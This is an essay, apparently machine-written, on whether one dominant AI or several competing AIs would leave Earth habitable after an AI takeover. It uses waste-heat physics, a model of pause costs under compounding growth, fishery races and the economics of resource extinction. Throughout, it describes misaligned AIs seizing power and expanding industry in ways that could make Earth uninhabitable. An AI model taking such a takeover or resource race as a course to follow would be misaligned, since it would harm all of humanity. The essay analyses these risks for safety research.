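# Would a single dominant AI leave Earth alone longer than competing AIs would?

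## How AI industry could make Earth uninhabitable, and why the number of owners might matter

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems that no longer follow human intentions gain effectively all power on Earth. People who study the possibility often classify takeovers by how many systems end up in charge. In a "unipolar" outcome, a sole owner, meaning a single AI or a group acting as one, controls every resource within reach. In a "multipolar" outcome, competing AIs of comparable power share the world, and none can dictate to the others. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) puts the same split in religious terms and describes a scenario in which competing AIs copy themselves until they reach the limit of the energy that Earth, the solar system or the galaxy can supply.

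To see whether the number of owners matters for human survival, suppose that the AIs are indifferent to people. They do not want to kill anyone or keep anyone alive, but they have aims and build whatever serves those aims. Assuming indifference separates the effects of the industry from any affection or malice, but it is a simplification. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that AIs which had seized power would more likely than not care at least slightly about human survival. He adds that a slight concern might still fail to protect people if many AIs were racing each other and could not coordinate.

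In December 2026, several companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are competing closely to build the most capable AI. No AI holds power of this kind, and the companies' models run in data centres that people own and operate.

### Death as a side effect

Side-effect extinction is human extinction caused by an activity not aimed at killing people. Here, that activity is industrial expansion, the fast growth of AI-run factories, robots, power plants and computers. Growth leads to more growth because robots build the factories that make more robots. Greenblatt thinks that if AIs had all the power and no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of this expansion.

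The simplest way AI industry could make Earth uninhabitable is by causing mass starvation. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a scenario in which robots become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food. Harvests shrink, and in some regions pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't harm machines. Within a few years after farming ends as an industry, most of the people still alive starve or die of other side effects, although nobody in the scenario aims to kill people.

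Andrew Critch told a similar story earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies hand their management to software because those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, in materials, construction and utilities, until they need nothing from anyone else. As they keep producing, they gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air. Both stories are illustrations, with no estimate of how likely any step is. They do show that an economy of machines could run well in conditions that kill people, so the damage would not appear in its accounts.

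Living things are also a resource. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that plants and animals hold chemical energy. He estimates, from memory and with a warning that he had not redone the calculation for years, that this is about as much energy as solar collectors on the same ground would gather in ten days. If he is right, burning the biosphere would bring a small, one-time gain, but an AI indifferent to life would weigh that gain only against the effort of collecting it.

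### Nine doublings

Of the ways AI industry could make Earth uninhabitable, heat is the one whose effect can be calculated. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, as the physicist Thomas Murphy explains in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). A planet gets rid of heat only by radiating it to space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that, at the growth rates of his day, human energy use would be comparable to sunlight in under two centuries. The effect has been small so far. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts present waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air.

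Sunlight reaches Earth at a rate of about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect 30% of it, which leaves about 1.2 × 10^17 watts to warm the planet. According to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), people use 633 exajoules of energy a year. That is 2 × 10^13 watts, or one six-thousandth of the absorbed sunlight.

If industry grew until its waste heat equaled a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs, it would release 1.2 × 10^16 watts, 600 times present energy use. Reaching that level would take slightly more than nine doublings. If an AI's industrial base doubled every year, this would take about nine years, and if it doubled every month, about nine months. At the historical pace of energy growth, roughly 2.3% a year, it would take some 280 years.

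The one-year figure has a fairly solid basis. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others to compute how fast an economy could reproduce its own machines and buildings if robots and computers did all the work and all output went into further growth. Binder assumed today's production methods, then allowed for poorer ores, more expensive fuel and construction delays. He found that the economy would double in 1.2 years if factories ran round the clock with normal stops for maintenance, and in nine months with no stops at all. Growth would be slower if part of the output went to consumption. Binder also finds that the present US economy would need several years to shift towards machinery and metals before it could grow this fast, so the nine years would not begin on the day of a takeover.

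A doubling time of one month is much more speculative, because it is a guess about technology that nobody has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes it as plausible that the number of robots could double in a matter of months, and uses fruit flies as a hint of how fast self-copying machines might multiply at their peak.

Both versions assume that energy use grows in step with industry. That is probably about right for an economy heavy in metals and construction, and the answer is not very sensitive to this assumption. If machines needed half as much energy for the same output, industry would reach the threshold one doubling later.

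A shortage of fuel would not stop the growth either. Nine years of annual doubling would consume about 470,000 exajoules in total, less than the 578,000 exajoules that Nachtrieb and Smith estimate for the world's coal resources. Burning that much coal would cause severe greenhouse warming on top of the direct heat. The deuterium in seawater, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, holds tens of millions of times more energy than the coal.

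The warming follows from the rule that a body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Write T₀ for the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C), and q for industrial heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight. The formula that Balbi and Lingam derive then becomes:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

With q = 0.1 the bracket comes to 0.024 and the warming to about 7 °C. Each further doubling of industry doubles q.

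| Doublings from present energy use | Industrial heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming once the temperature settles | Threshold near that warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.5% | 6 °C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 10 | 17% | 12 °C | Large regions too hot for humans and other placental mammals |
| 11 | 34% | 22 °C | |
| 12 | 68% | 40 °C | "Moist greenhouse": the planet starts to lose its water |

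Balbi and Lingam gathered the thresholds from earlier work on heat stress, extinctions and planetary climates. Seven degrees of warming would wreck farming in much of the world but would not by itself kill everyone. It is alarming because it is so close to temperatures that would. Three more doublings of industry would cause a moist greenhouse, in which the oceans are no longer stable. Between the thirteenth and fourteenth doublings, the surface would reach the boiling point of water, which Nachtrieb and Smith call the "Kelvin Limit". People would have about three years between seven degrees and the loss of the oceans' stability if industry doubled every year, and about three months if it doubled every month.

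The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as changes in the make-up of the air as the planet warms, so the true warming is probably greater. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with a detailed climate simulation for industrial regions, the formula gave 0.36 °C and the simulation 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula also gives the temperature after the planet has had time to settle, but oceans warm slowly. By a rough estimate, the extra 24 watts per square metre at q = 0.1 would warm the top hundred metres of the sea by about two degrees a year. If the industry doubled every month, its heat output would pass the level for each threshold well before the sea reached the matching temperature.

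The amount of warming also depends on the source of the energy. Fusion, fission and coal release stored energy as heat, and power beamed down from space also adds heat. Panels on the ground mostly use light that would have warmed the planet anyway. Their extra heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected, and for ideal panels this is only about 30% of the power they deliver. An industry that ran on such panels would cause about 2 °C of warming at q = 0.1 instead of 7 °C. But real panels turn perhaps a quarter of the light into electricity. At that efficiency, 1.2 × 10^16 watts would take about 1.4 × 10^14 square metres of panels, close to the whole land surface of Earth, even if the air and clouds let all the light through. Avoiding most of the heat this way would therefore still mean losing farmland.

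Industry could also expand into space. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, or between eleven and twelve doublings, and that solar power in space could raise it a billionfold more. Growth at the far end of that range would require a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors around the Sun that together capture most of its light. A swarm would leave Earth dark and frozen unless its builders left a gap for the planet, which intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures put the Sun's full output about 44 doublings above present energy use, so blocked sunlight would normally become a problem long after heat does. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, argues in a comment on Soares's post that damage to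 the climate from rapid industrialisation is both more important than a Dyson swarm and easier to believe. Blocked sunlight matters most if an AI has kept its factories off Earth and people have survived the early years.

### One owner or many

Whether industry on Earth stops growing before the tenth doubling depends on who can stop it, so the number of AIs may matter.

People pick blackberries beside a public footpath while they are still red and sour, because anyone who waits for them to ripen comes back to a bare bush. The bush is an open-access resource, meaning that nobody owns it and the berries go to whoever takes them first. If the same bush is in a walled garden with a sole owner, she can leave the berries until September without losing any to other people. She might still pick them in July because she is hungry, or dig up the bush on the first day to build a shed there.

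After an AI takeover, people could no longer enforce their claims to land, sea or air. Competing AIs would then each have a reason to use Earth's resources before the others did, unless they agreed to divide the planet or leave it alone. A sole owner could leave the resources unused without losing them to a rival.

One of two opposing views is that a single dominant AI would leave Earth alone longer. With no rivals to lose Earth to, it could build elsewhere first and use Earth much later, while competing AIs would have to take what they could before the others did. Christiano leans toward this view. He considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because acting a few days faster could win one AI a far larger share of resources, even though the AIs as a whole would gain little from the speed.

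Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares leads, argue instead that a sole owner would take Earth early anyway. Its factories would already be on Earth, which is also the nearest large supply of matter, and an AI with no interest in people would have no reason to work around them. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues that the size of the solar system would not protect the planet. If they are right, the nine doublings could all happen on Earth even if the AI had no rival.

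## Why competing AIs cannot afford to wait

Christiano's argument about speed depends on whether the other AIs also wait. In his 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that keeping Earth liveable would slow the AIs' growth by closer to a month than a year. If every AI waited that month, they would all get nearly the same things slightly later. If only one AI waited, the others would spend the month taking resources it could have had.

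Christiano's argument covers war as well as growth. An AI fighting an equal may have to build quickly, or seize resources that people depend on, to avoid losing. He thinks weak AIs could be in a similar position during the takeover, when they might carry out threats against people to make them back down.

His comment gives no figures for how large a share a few days would win. A small model can supply them.

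### What a pause costs

Suppose two AIs, A and B, start with industries of equal size, and each industry doubles in a time T. A then stops growing for a time d, perhaps while it moves factories away from places where people live, and afterwards carries on at its old rate. At any later time t, B's industry has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T) and A's by a factor of 2^((t − d)/T). Dividing A's industry by the total gives A's share, and t drops out:

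A's share = 1 / (1 + 2^(d/T))

The share depends only on d/T, the number of doublings that A missed. It never recovers, because B stays the same multiple of A's size while both keep growing.

| Doubling time (T) | Pause (d) | B's size compared with A's | A's share | Part of its original half that A loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 month | 1.06 times | 48.6% | 2.9% |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 times | 33% | 33% |
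| 1 month | 1 year | 4,096 times | 0.02% | 99.95% |

In this model, a lead of a couple of days gives an AI a much larger share only if industry doubles every few days. With Binder's doubling time of about a year, a two-day pause would leave A with a 49.9% share. Christiano's claim therefore holds only if growth is much faster or an AI can turn a small lead into a large one, such as through war.

Even so, 2.9% is a lot for A to give up to spare Earth. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, estimates that AIs as a whole would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could ever reach by delaying about a month. Competition makes the loss about thirty million times larger for the AI that waits. Greenblatt thinks AIs are about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, but he gives only about a 30% chance that they would give up more than a thousandth of their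 resources for it. With annual doubling, A would lose nearly thirty times that much by pausing for a month. The race can therefore matter even without an overwhelming lead for B, as long as waiting would make A lose more than a mildly caring AI would give up to spare Earth.

Pausing reduces A's share of industry even if the AIs don't start out equal. If A starts with a share s of all industry, a pause leaves it with s / (s + (1 − s) × 2^(d/T)). For a pause of one doubling, one of two equal AIs loses a third of what it had, and one of ten equal AIs loses 47%. Adding more equal competitors increases the loss only modestly, so two are enough to cause most of it. An AI that already holds 99% of industry loses only 1% of what it had, and a sole owner loses no share at all. The fraction A loses by waiting falls steadily as its starting share rises, with no sharp line between having competitors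 and having none.

Compound growth makes the loss permanent. If each AI added a fixed amount of industry every year whatever its size, A would lose one month's output from the pause, and its share would drift back towards half. The model also assumes that A cannot catch up by copying B's designs. Copying would probably help A recover some of the loss, although A would still have to build the factories.

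The assumption of a constant doubling time probably makes the loss look too small. *The industrial explosion* describes growth in three stages: first people working under the direction of AI, then robots that build more robots about once a year, and finally machines that build things on a very small scale. If growth speeds up like this, a one-month lag amounts to more and more doublings. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, makes a similar argument about countries and suggests that a leading country could end up with more than 99% of world output. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a one-month pause at the start leaves A with 48.6% of all industry after the first doubling, about 40% after twenty and about 24% after thirty.

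### How a small lead could win everything

The pause model divides resources among the AIs in proportion to their size. Stars and planets may not be divided this way, because the first AI to reach each one could take all of it.

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) worked out what would happen if two groups set out from the same place at the same time to claim as much of the universe as they could. Each group turns part of its resources into probes and uses the rest to power their launch. If each group can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources can send a probe of the same mass, but with more energy behind it, to every destination its rival has chosen. Its probes travel faster and arrive first, so it takes every place they both want.

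In the pause model, an AI that waited for a month while industry doubled every year would have 48.6% of the resources at launch, and its rival would have 51.4%. Under Sandberg's assumptions, the rival would get there first every time, so the AI that waited would lose much more than 1.4 percentage points.

Sandberg's argument depends heavily on those assumptions. He supposes that nobody can take a place once another group has settled it, because the settler could destroy the local matter before surrendering it. An invader would spend resources and gain nothing. He also assumes that neither side can keep secrets. A poorer group acting in secret could put all its energy into a few very fast probes and win a handful of good targets. If the richer group noticed, it could do the same and still win those targets, though it would have to give up some others, at least at first.

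Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can travel without breaking up. Once both groups' probes reach that speed, extra energy no longer helps. Success then depends on launching early and on luck, so the group with fewer resources still has some chance of winning.

Launching early is not always best, though. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a probe that is faster by a billionth of the speed of light makes up for leaving a year later, so a group may do better to use that year to gather resources. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources uses them all to reach a star 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. A weaker group would take 361 years if it set out directly, but could arrive after 214 if it first collected material from nearby stars. It would lose if it collected for less than seven years or more than forty.

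This weakens the idea that every day counts, since an AI can delay its launch if it grows in the meantime. But A gives up that growth when it pauses to spare Earth. Sandberg's example also suggests why competitors would want nearby material early, even if they cared mostly about distant stars.

### Racing for fish

Nobody has seen AIs compete for planets, so the evidence for how such a race would go has to come from human competition. Fishing is a well-documented case of people racing for something nobody owns.

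Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced most of what people called overfishing to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning the value of the catch left after paying for boats, fuel and labour. In 1951, Gordon had seen the problem on Prince Edward Island, where lobster landings had not risen for years although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially.

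A made-up fishing ground shows how the rent disappears. Suppose a boat costs $2,000 a week to run, and each boat's weekly catch is worth $10,000 minus $1,000 for every boat on the ground. With four boats, each lands $6,000 of fish and clears $4,000, so the rent is $16,000 a week. That is the most the ground can earn, so a single owner would stop at four. If anyone may fish, a fifth boat joins because it can clear $3,000, even though it cuts everyone else's catch. More boats follow until there are eight, each landing $2,000 of fish and just covering its costs. Together they catch less than the four boats did, and no rent is left.

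The waste is much smaller with only two competitors. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, points out that two are enough to cause some waste, but that part of the value survives when some fishers have lower costs than others. If two companies shared the made-up ground and each chose the size of its own fleet, they would send five or six boats between them and keep $12,000 to $15,000 of the $16,000. The complete loss that Gordon described requires many competitors. An AI race can cause large losses with only two because the losses compound. A fishing company that stays in port for a week can go out the next week with the same boats, whereas an AI that misses a doubling stays behind.

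Holding back alone also does little good. Karpoff quotes a 1919 report on Alaska's fish canneries by two US government biologists, who wrote that if one canner leaves fish in the water to spawn, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans" whatever he spares.

If one of two equal AIs moved all its industry off Earth, the other's waste heat would still reach a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs, only one doubling of industry later. If one of ten equal AIs left, the delay would be about 0.15 doublings, or eight weeks if industry doubles every year. In that case, an AI that left out of concern for people would give up part of its future to delay the heating by about two months. Greenblatt similarly argues that if even some AIs want to expand fast, the expansion will happen unless the AIs with no interest in growth reach an agreement with them or fight them.

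Pacific halibut fishing is an extreme example of such a race. For decades, regulators limited the fleet's total annual catch but not the catch of any single boat, and they closed the season when the fleet reached the limit. Gordon criticised these rules in 1953 because they encouraged each fisherman to use more expensive methods to get a bigger share of a fixed catch. According to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, the fleet was already reaching its limits earlier and earlier in the 1940s.

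Almost any vessel, even an open skiff, could be used to fish for halibut, and by the mid-1980s about 3,500 boats were taking part, according to Kotlarov's *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (2018). In the last years of the race, the fleet landed its whole annual limit of about 43 million pounds in a few days, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*.

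In 1995 the US government gave each qualifying boat owner or leaseholder a fixed percentage of the annual catch. They could sell these quotas. The fishing season became about a hundred times longer.

| Year | Length of the halibut season off Alaska | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | about 125 days | Limit for the whole fleet |
| 1980 | about 25 days | Limit for the whole fleet |
| Late 1980s | 2 to 3 days | Limit for the whole fleet |
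| 1995 | 245 days | Individual quotas |
| 2024 | 267 days | Individual quotas |

The 1995 figure comes from the opening and closing dates in the Federal Register (1995), the US government's official journal, and the 2024 figure comes from NOAA Fisheries (2024), the agency that manages the quotas. Kotlarov's average of 145 days since 1995 does not fit these dates and is probably a mistake.

Lost or abandoned hooks keep killing fish, and Kotlarov reports that after the season was lengthened, halibut losses of this kind fell from an average of 1.8 million pounds a year to 180,000. Deaths at sea also fell. Prices rose because buyers could get fresh halibut for most of the year, whereas before 1995 most of the catch was sold frozen.

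Regulators left boats off the US Pacific Northwest out of the quota programme, and their 1995 season still consisted of one-day openings. According to the Federal Register notice, the commercial fleet there would probably catch more than its allowance in the first ten hours. The two fisheries differed in size and in other ways, so the comparison is not a clean experiment, but both caught the same species in the same year.

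Quotas ended the halibut race without putting one company in charge. Thousands of people still fished, but they could wait for good weather or a better price because nobody else could catch their share. The number of competitors alone therefore doesn't determine whether they race. Several AIs might leave Earth alone if each could be sure of keeping what it left unused, but after a takeover they would have to provide that security themselves, by force or by agreement.

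Keeping newcomers out would not be enough to let competing AIs wait. In the early 1980s the council that manages Alaska's fisheries voted to ban new boats from the halibut fishery for three years. The White House budget office objected that the existing boats would go on racing, and the government dropped the plan.

Expecting a settlement can even speed up a race. Before 1995, fishermen foresaw that the government would base quotas on past catches, and some kept fishing at a loss to build a record. Competing AIs that expected to divide Earth or the solar system according to size would have the same reason to grow as fast as possible beforehand.

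Quotas did not guarantee plenty of fish, either. Kotlarov writes that the amount of halibut in the sea was near a historic low two decades later, partly because the fish were growing more slowly. The halibut case is good evidence that secure ownership removes the hurry, but weaker evidence that it protects the resource.

### When a competitor can afford to wait

Greenblatt warns that an AI's slight concern for people might not protect them in an uncoordinated race if keeping them alive would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. If it would take only a small fraction, an AI can race and spare people at the same time.

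In the pause model, the loss from pausing has to be very small. With annual doubling, A loses a thousandth of its resources if it pauses for about one day. With monthly doubling, it loses that much in about two hours. Christiano thinks that on the most extreme views of how fast AI would develop, keeping Earth liveable would take only hours or days. But industry would presumably double much faster on those views too, and the loss depends on the number of doublings missed. A loses about 3.5% of its resources by missing a tenth of a doubling, whether that takes five weeks or an afternoon.

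Keeping people alive may slow an AI down much less than keeping Earth liveable, however. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a slight concern for people might still boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. Suppose two equal AIs together produce waste heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Each would be using about 300 times as much energy as humanity uses today. Either could supply a shelter with humanity's present energy use by giving up one three-hundredth of its own, which would set it back about as much as a pause of under two days if its energy use doubled every year. Each further doubling would halve the delay. A real shelter would also need food, air and cooling, so the delay would be longer, but probably still far shorter than a month.

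A shelter also works even if the other AIs do not hold back, as long as none of them attacks it. The race is therefore a stronger reason to expect Earth to become uninhabitable than to expect every human to die. AIs with no concern for people would not build a shelter, however few resources it took.

Slow growth would also weaken Christiano's argument. If industry doubled every thirty years, the historical pace of energy growth, A could pause for a month and lose about a thousandth. A would also seem to lose little by waiting in the slow years before the economy shifts towards making machines, but the lag would set it back more once growth sped up.

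The AIs might choose to grow slowly, but in Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder discusses why competition makes this restraint unstable. It is unstable in the pause model because any AI that abandons the pause gains on all the others.

Competing AIs could also leave land unused if it were easy to defend, because they would not have to build on it to keep it. Sandberg describes settlers who would rather destroy their resources than surrender them. An AI able to do the same could leave a forest standing without much fear of invasion, so each AI could keep its own part of Earth wild.

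Easy defence may not be enough to let competing AIs leave land empty. An AI that did so would grow more slowly and eventually have to hold off much larger rivals. If it missed a dozen doublings, they would be 4,096 times its size. Defending land also would not protect the climate, which all the AIs share. An AI could guard a whole continent, and factories elsewhere could still make it too hot for people.

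If nobody could take a place from its first owner, the race for unclaimed places would not slow down, because arriving first would matter even more.

Finally, the race might not last long enough to ruin the planet. Soares, replying to Christiano, wrote that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. In the pause model, a lead never widens by itself, and an AI would need to be about 6.6 doublings ahead to hold 99% of industry. A war or accelerating growth could end the race much sooner than that model implies. If it ended within the first few doublings, the competing AIs would have done only part of the damage, and Earth's future would depend on what the winner wanted to do with it.

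## When a sole owner leaves a resource unused

A single dominant AI would own Earth much as a company owns a private forest. Since at least the 1930s, economists have studied when such owners leave resources unused, mostly mines, fisheries and timber. They found that an owner with no rivals can wait without losing the resource to someone else, but will wait only if it gains by doing so.

Gordon's article on overfishing compared an open-access fishery with one under a sole owner, who would fish less and earn more. A year later, the Canadian economist Anthony Scott replied in *The Fishery* (1955) that the comparison depends on how far ahead the owner looks. One of his former students explained in a speech to fisheries economists, NAAFE's *Tribute to Anthony Scott on the Fiftieth Anniversary* (2005), that under Gordon's assumptions, a sole owner who cares only about the current season fishes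 just as hard as an open-access fleet. The two differ only if the owner also considers how this season's catch affects later ones.

Gordon assumed that, for a given number of fish in the sea, one boat's catch does not depend on how many other boats are out. Boats therefore harm each other only by leaving fewer fish for later. An owner who planned to give up the fishing ground in the autumn would not care about that, and would send out every boat that covered its costs. Under open access, a boat gains nothing by leaving a fish in the sea, whereas a sole owner can gain from it, but only in the future.

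### The waiting rule

Scott treated fish in the sea as capital, like money in a bank, and the same treatment gives a rule for any resource. Suppose an owner could get a value V by using a resource today. If she does, and puts the proceeds into something that earns a yearly return r, she has V(1 + r) after a year. If she waits, the resource grows in value by a fraction g. It may also bring her some benefit b just by being there, such as fees from visitors. And there is a chance h that somebody else takes it before the year is out. If g and h are small, waiting gives her, on average, about V(1 + g − h) + b, so it is at least as good as using the resource now when:

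g + b/V ≥ r + h

With no visitors and no thieves, the condition reduces to g ≥ r, so an owner leaves a resource alone only while its value in place grows at least as fast as the return on using it.

An owner whose $100,000 stand of trees gains 7% in value a year makes more by leaving it standing if she can earn only 5% elsewhere. After a year the trees are worth $107,000, whereas cutting them now and investing the money would leave her with $105,000. Trees grow more slowly as they age, and once the rate drops below 5% she does better to cut. In practice she would cut somewhat earlier, because felling old trees makes room for young ones.

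The term h accounts for the whole difference between competition and sole ownership. If a rival would almost certainly take whatever an AI left before the year was out, h is close to 1, and waiting is worth almost nothing however fast the resource grows. Even if the chance were only one in two, the resource would have to double in value within the year to make up for the risk. For a sole owner with a secure hold, h is zero, but the return r is unchanged.

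The prospect of a loss makes an owner use a resource sooner, even if the loss would come from a government rather than a competitor. Hotelling (1931), in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources*, proved that a mine owner who expects a yearly tax on the mine's value will dig exactly as if the interest rate had risen by the rate of the tax. Johnson (1987), in *Testimony of Dr. M. Bruce Johnson*, made a similar argument to California legislators on behalf of forest owners, saying that owners who fear the state will forbid logging later will log now. He was testifying against regulation, but his reasoning is sound. An AI that thought it might lose Earth some day would also have a positive h, even if it knew of no rival.

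### The redwoods of Pacific Lumber

The hearings where Johnson testified were about a sole owner that had sped up its logging. Pacific Lumber owned nearly 200,000 acres in northern California, including more redwoods than any other private owner had, and nobody else could cut its trees. For decades it had mostly cut selected trees and left others standing. Charles Hurwitz, a Houston investor, bid for the company in late 1985 and took control through his firm Maxxam, in a deal worth nearly $900 million.

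| | Before the takeover | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Timber cut each year | 137 million board feet | 248 million board feet |
| Time until the old-growth redwoods ran out | 30 to 40 years | 20 years |
| Debt | None | $770 million |

The harvest figures come from *Firm's Plan to Curb Timber Cutting Called 'Fairy Tale'* and the others from *A Tale of Two Owners*, both in the Los Angeles Times. (A board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and an inch thick.) According to an account on History News Network, the state approved 52 logging plans for Maxxam in 1986, covering 10,855 acres, more than twice the previous year's total.

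The waiting rule explains why the old trees were cut first. Young redwoods grow by 6% to 8% a year, while trees several hundred years old hardly grow, so their g is about zero. Old-growth timber also sold for $1,500 to $1,800 per thousand board feet, compared with $600 or $700 for younger wood. An owner interested only in money would cut the ancient trees and leave the young ones.

It is less clear why Maxxam cut faster than the previous managers. John Campbell, a Pacific Lumber executive, told the legislators that a primary reason was the need to pay off the takeover debt. Expensive debt raises r in the rule, because each dollar of timber income used to repay it saves a high rate of interest. But DeAngelo and DeAngelo (1998), in *Ancient redwoods and the politics of finance*, concluded that the debt-financed takeover was not what threatened Headwaters Forest, the largest ancient redwood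 forest in private hands. Gideon Kanner, a lawyer whose firm represented Pacific Lumber, set out their evidence in the Los Angeles Business Journal. The old managers had not surveyed their timber since 1956, and the company owned 45% more old growth than they thought. They were already logging 1,200 acres of virgin forest a year, and at that pace would have finished by about 1999.

That date is hard to reconcile with the 30 to 40 years that company officials gave in the 1980s, and Kanner had a client to defend. Still, if the DeAngelos are right, Pacific Lumber is a better example, because the gentler owner was also using up the ancient trees and cut them more slowly partly by mistake. Ownership was equally secure under the old and new managers, so each could choose how fast to cut, and neither chose to keep the trees.

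The Headwaters forest survived because the US government wanted to preserve it and could pay for it. In 1996 the government agreed to buy it for $380 million. After an AI takeover, people would probably have nothing to offer the AI that it could not take from them anyway.

### Owners who use up a species

Old redwoods are a special case because they have stopped growing. A sole owner may also find it profitable to wipe out a population that is still growing, if it grows too slowly. Colin Clark proved this for animals in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), and his best-known application was to blue whales.

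Suppose one company owns 50,000 whales, which can increase by at most 4% a year, and earns $10,000 from each whale it kills. It could kill 2,000 whales a year forever, for an annual income of $20 million, or kill all 50,000 at once and invest the $500 million. At 10% interest, the investment would yield $50 million a year, so killing them all is more profitable. At 3%, it would yield only $15 million, so the company earns more by keeping its whales. Extinction is therefore more profitable when the interest rate exceeds the whales' maximum growth rate. Clark's result also requires that catching the last whale costs less than the whale sells for.

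In this case, a species can go extinct even if its owner has no rival and makes no mistake. The economist Timothy Swanson wrote in 1994 that a species dies out because people see it as "an inferior asset" (quoted in Fraser, Roberts and Brock, *The economics of species extinction*).

Clark also assumed that the profit per whale is the same however many the company catches at once. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that if catching many whales at once lowers the profit on each, a high interest rate leads to extinction only when the stock is small to begin with.

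A low interest rate does not always save a species either. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper (1988) studied species whose deaths outnumber births below a minimum population. She proved that if the stock is close enough to that minimum, an owner does best to harvest it to extinction at any positive discount rate, provided that catching animals below the minimum is profitable. Lewis and Schmalensee had stated the result in 1977, but their proof was faulty.

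Near the minimum, a population grows so slowly that a patient owner has to wait a very long time for a larger herd. Say the minimum is 1,000 animals, the herd has 1,010, and the surplus of ten grows by at most 5% a year. The herd needs at least 94 years to reach 2,000. At a discount rate of 2%, a dollar of profit 94 years from now is worth about 15 cents today, whereas a dollar from killing the herd now is worth the full dollar. With a herd of 1,001, the wait is at least 141 years and the later dollar is worth about six cents.

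Cropper adds that open-access harvesting may have brought the stock so low. A race between AIs could similarly damage the biosphere. A winner with a modest use for a living biosphere might have kept a healthy one, but might not wait centuries for a badly damaged one to recover.

Other economists doubted that profit alone would often lead to extinction. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, criticised a 1977 model by Vernon Smith in which a sole owner would wipe out any species that grew slowly enough. Smith had assumed that each fisherman catches less as more fishermen join in, even if the number of fish stays the same. Sinn thought that the catch per fisherman depends mainly on how dense the fish are. As fish become rare, each one costs more to find, until fishing is no longer profitable. If finding a fish costs $100 when there are 100,000 of them, and twice as much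 each time their number halves, a fisherman who can sell each fish for $5,000 stops when 2,000 are left. A species could then survive no matter how slowly it grew.

Sinn named two exceptions. Herding fish, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may be easy to catch down to the last shoal. And if a species needs 3,000 animals to survive, it will still die out if hunting stops at 2,000. Fraser and colleagues report that many researchers share Sinn's general view and think overhunting usually drives a species extinct only in combination with something else, such as habitat loss.

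Sinn's objection would offer people little protection from an AI. An AI that burned plants and animals for fuel would probably stop before it reached the last of them, because the remaining ones would take more and more effort to collect. But extinction as a side effect involves no hunting. Heat from industry reaches remote valleys as well as cities without any extra effort by the AI, so an AI's expansion is much more like habitat loss than whaling.

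### Why monopolists go slowly

Monopolies are known for holding back production, which might suggest that a sole owner of Earth would be slow to use it. Hotelling explained the incentive to wait in the case of mines. Ore in the ground doesn't grow, so a mine owner gains by waiting only if the price rises. In a competitive market, she is indifferent between selling a tonne now and selling it later if the price minus the cost of digging rises at the rate of interest. At 4% interest, that difference would have to double about every eighteen years.

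If the owner of the only mine sells an extra tonne today, she lowers the price of every other tonne she sells today, so the extra tonne earns her less than its price. She therefore spreads her sales over a longer period. In Hotelling's worked example, a monopolist empties the mine in about 23 years, compared with about 17 for a mine run for the greatest benefit of society.

Hotelling thought monopolists generally tended to empty a mine more slowly than competing owners would, though the size of the effect depends on the buyers. If a 1% increase in sales always lowers the price by the same percentage, an extra tonne brings the monopolist a fixed fraction of its price. If digging also costs nothing, her income from an extra tonne rises at the rate of interest exactly when the price does, so she empties the mine no more slowly than competing owners would.

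A monopolist leaves ore in the ground so that customers will pay more for the rest. An AI that had taken over would be digging iron for its own factories, so it could not raise its income by making iron scarce. It might still dig gradually if its factories could use only so much metal each year, but that would limit how fast it dug without giving it a reason to delay starting.

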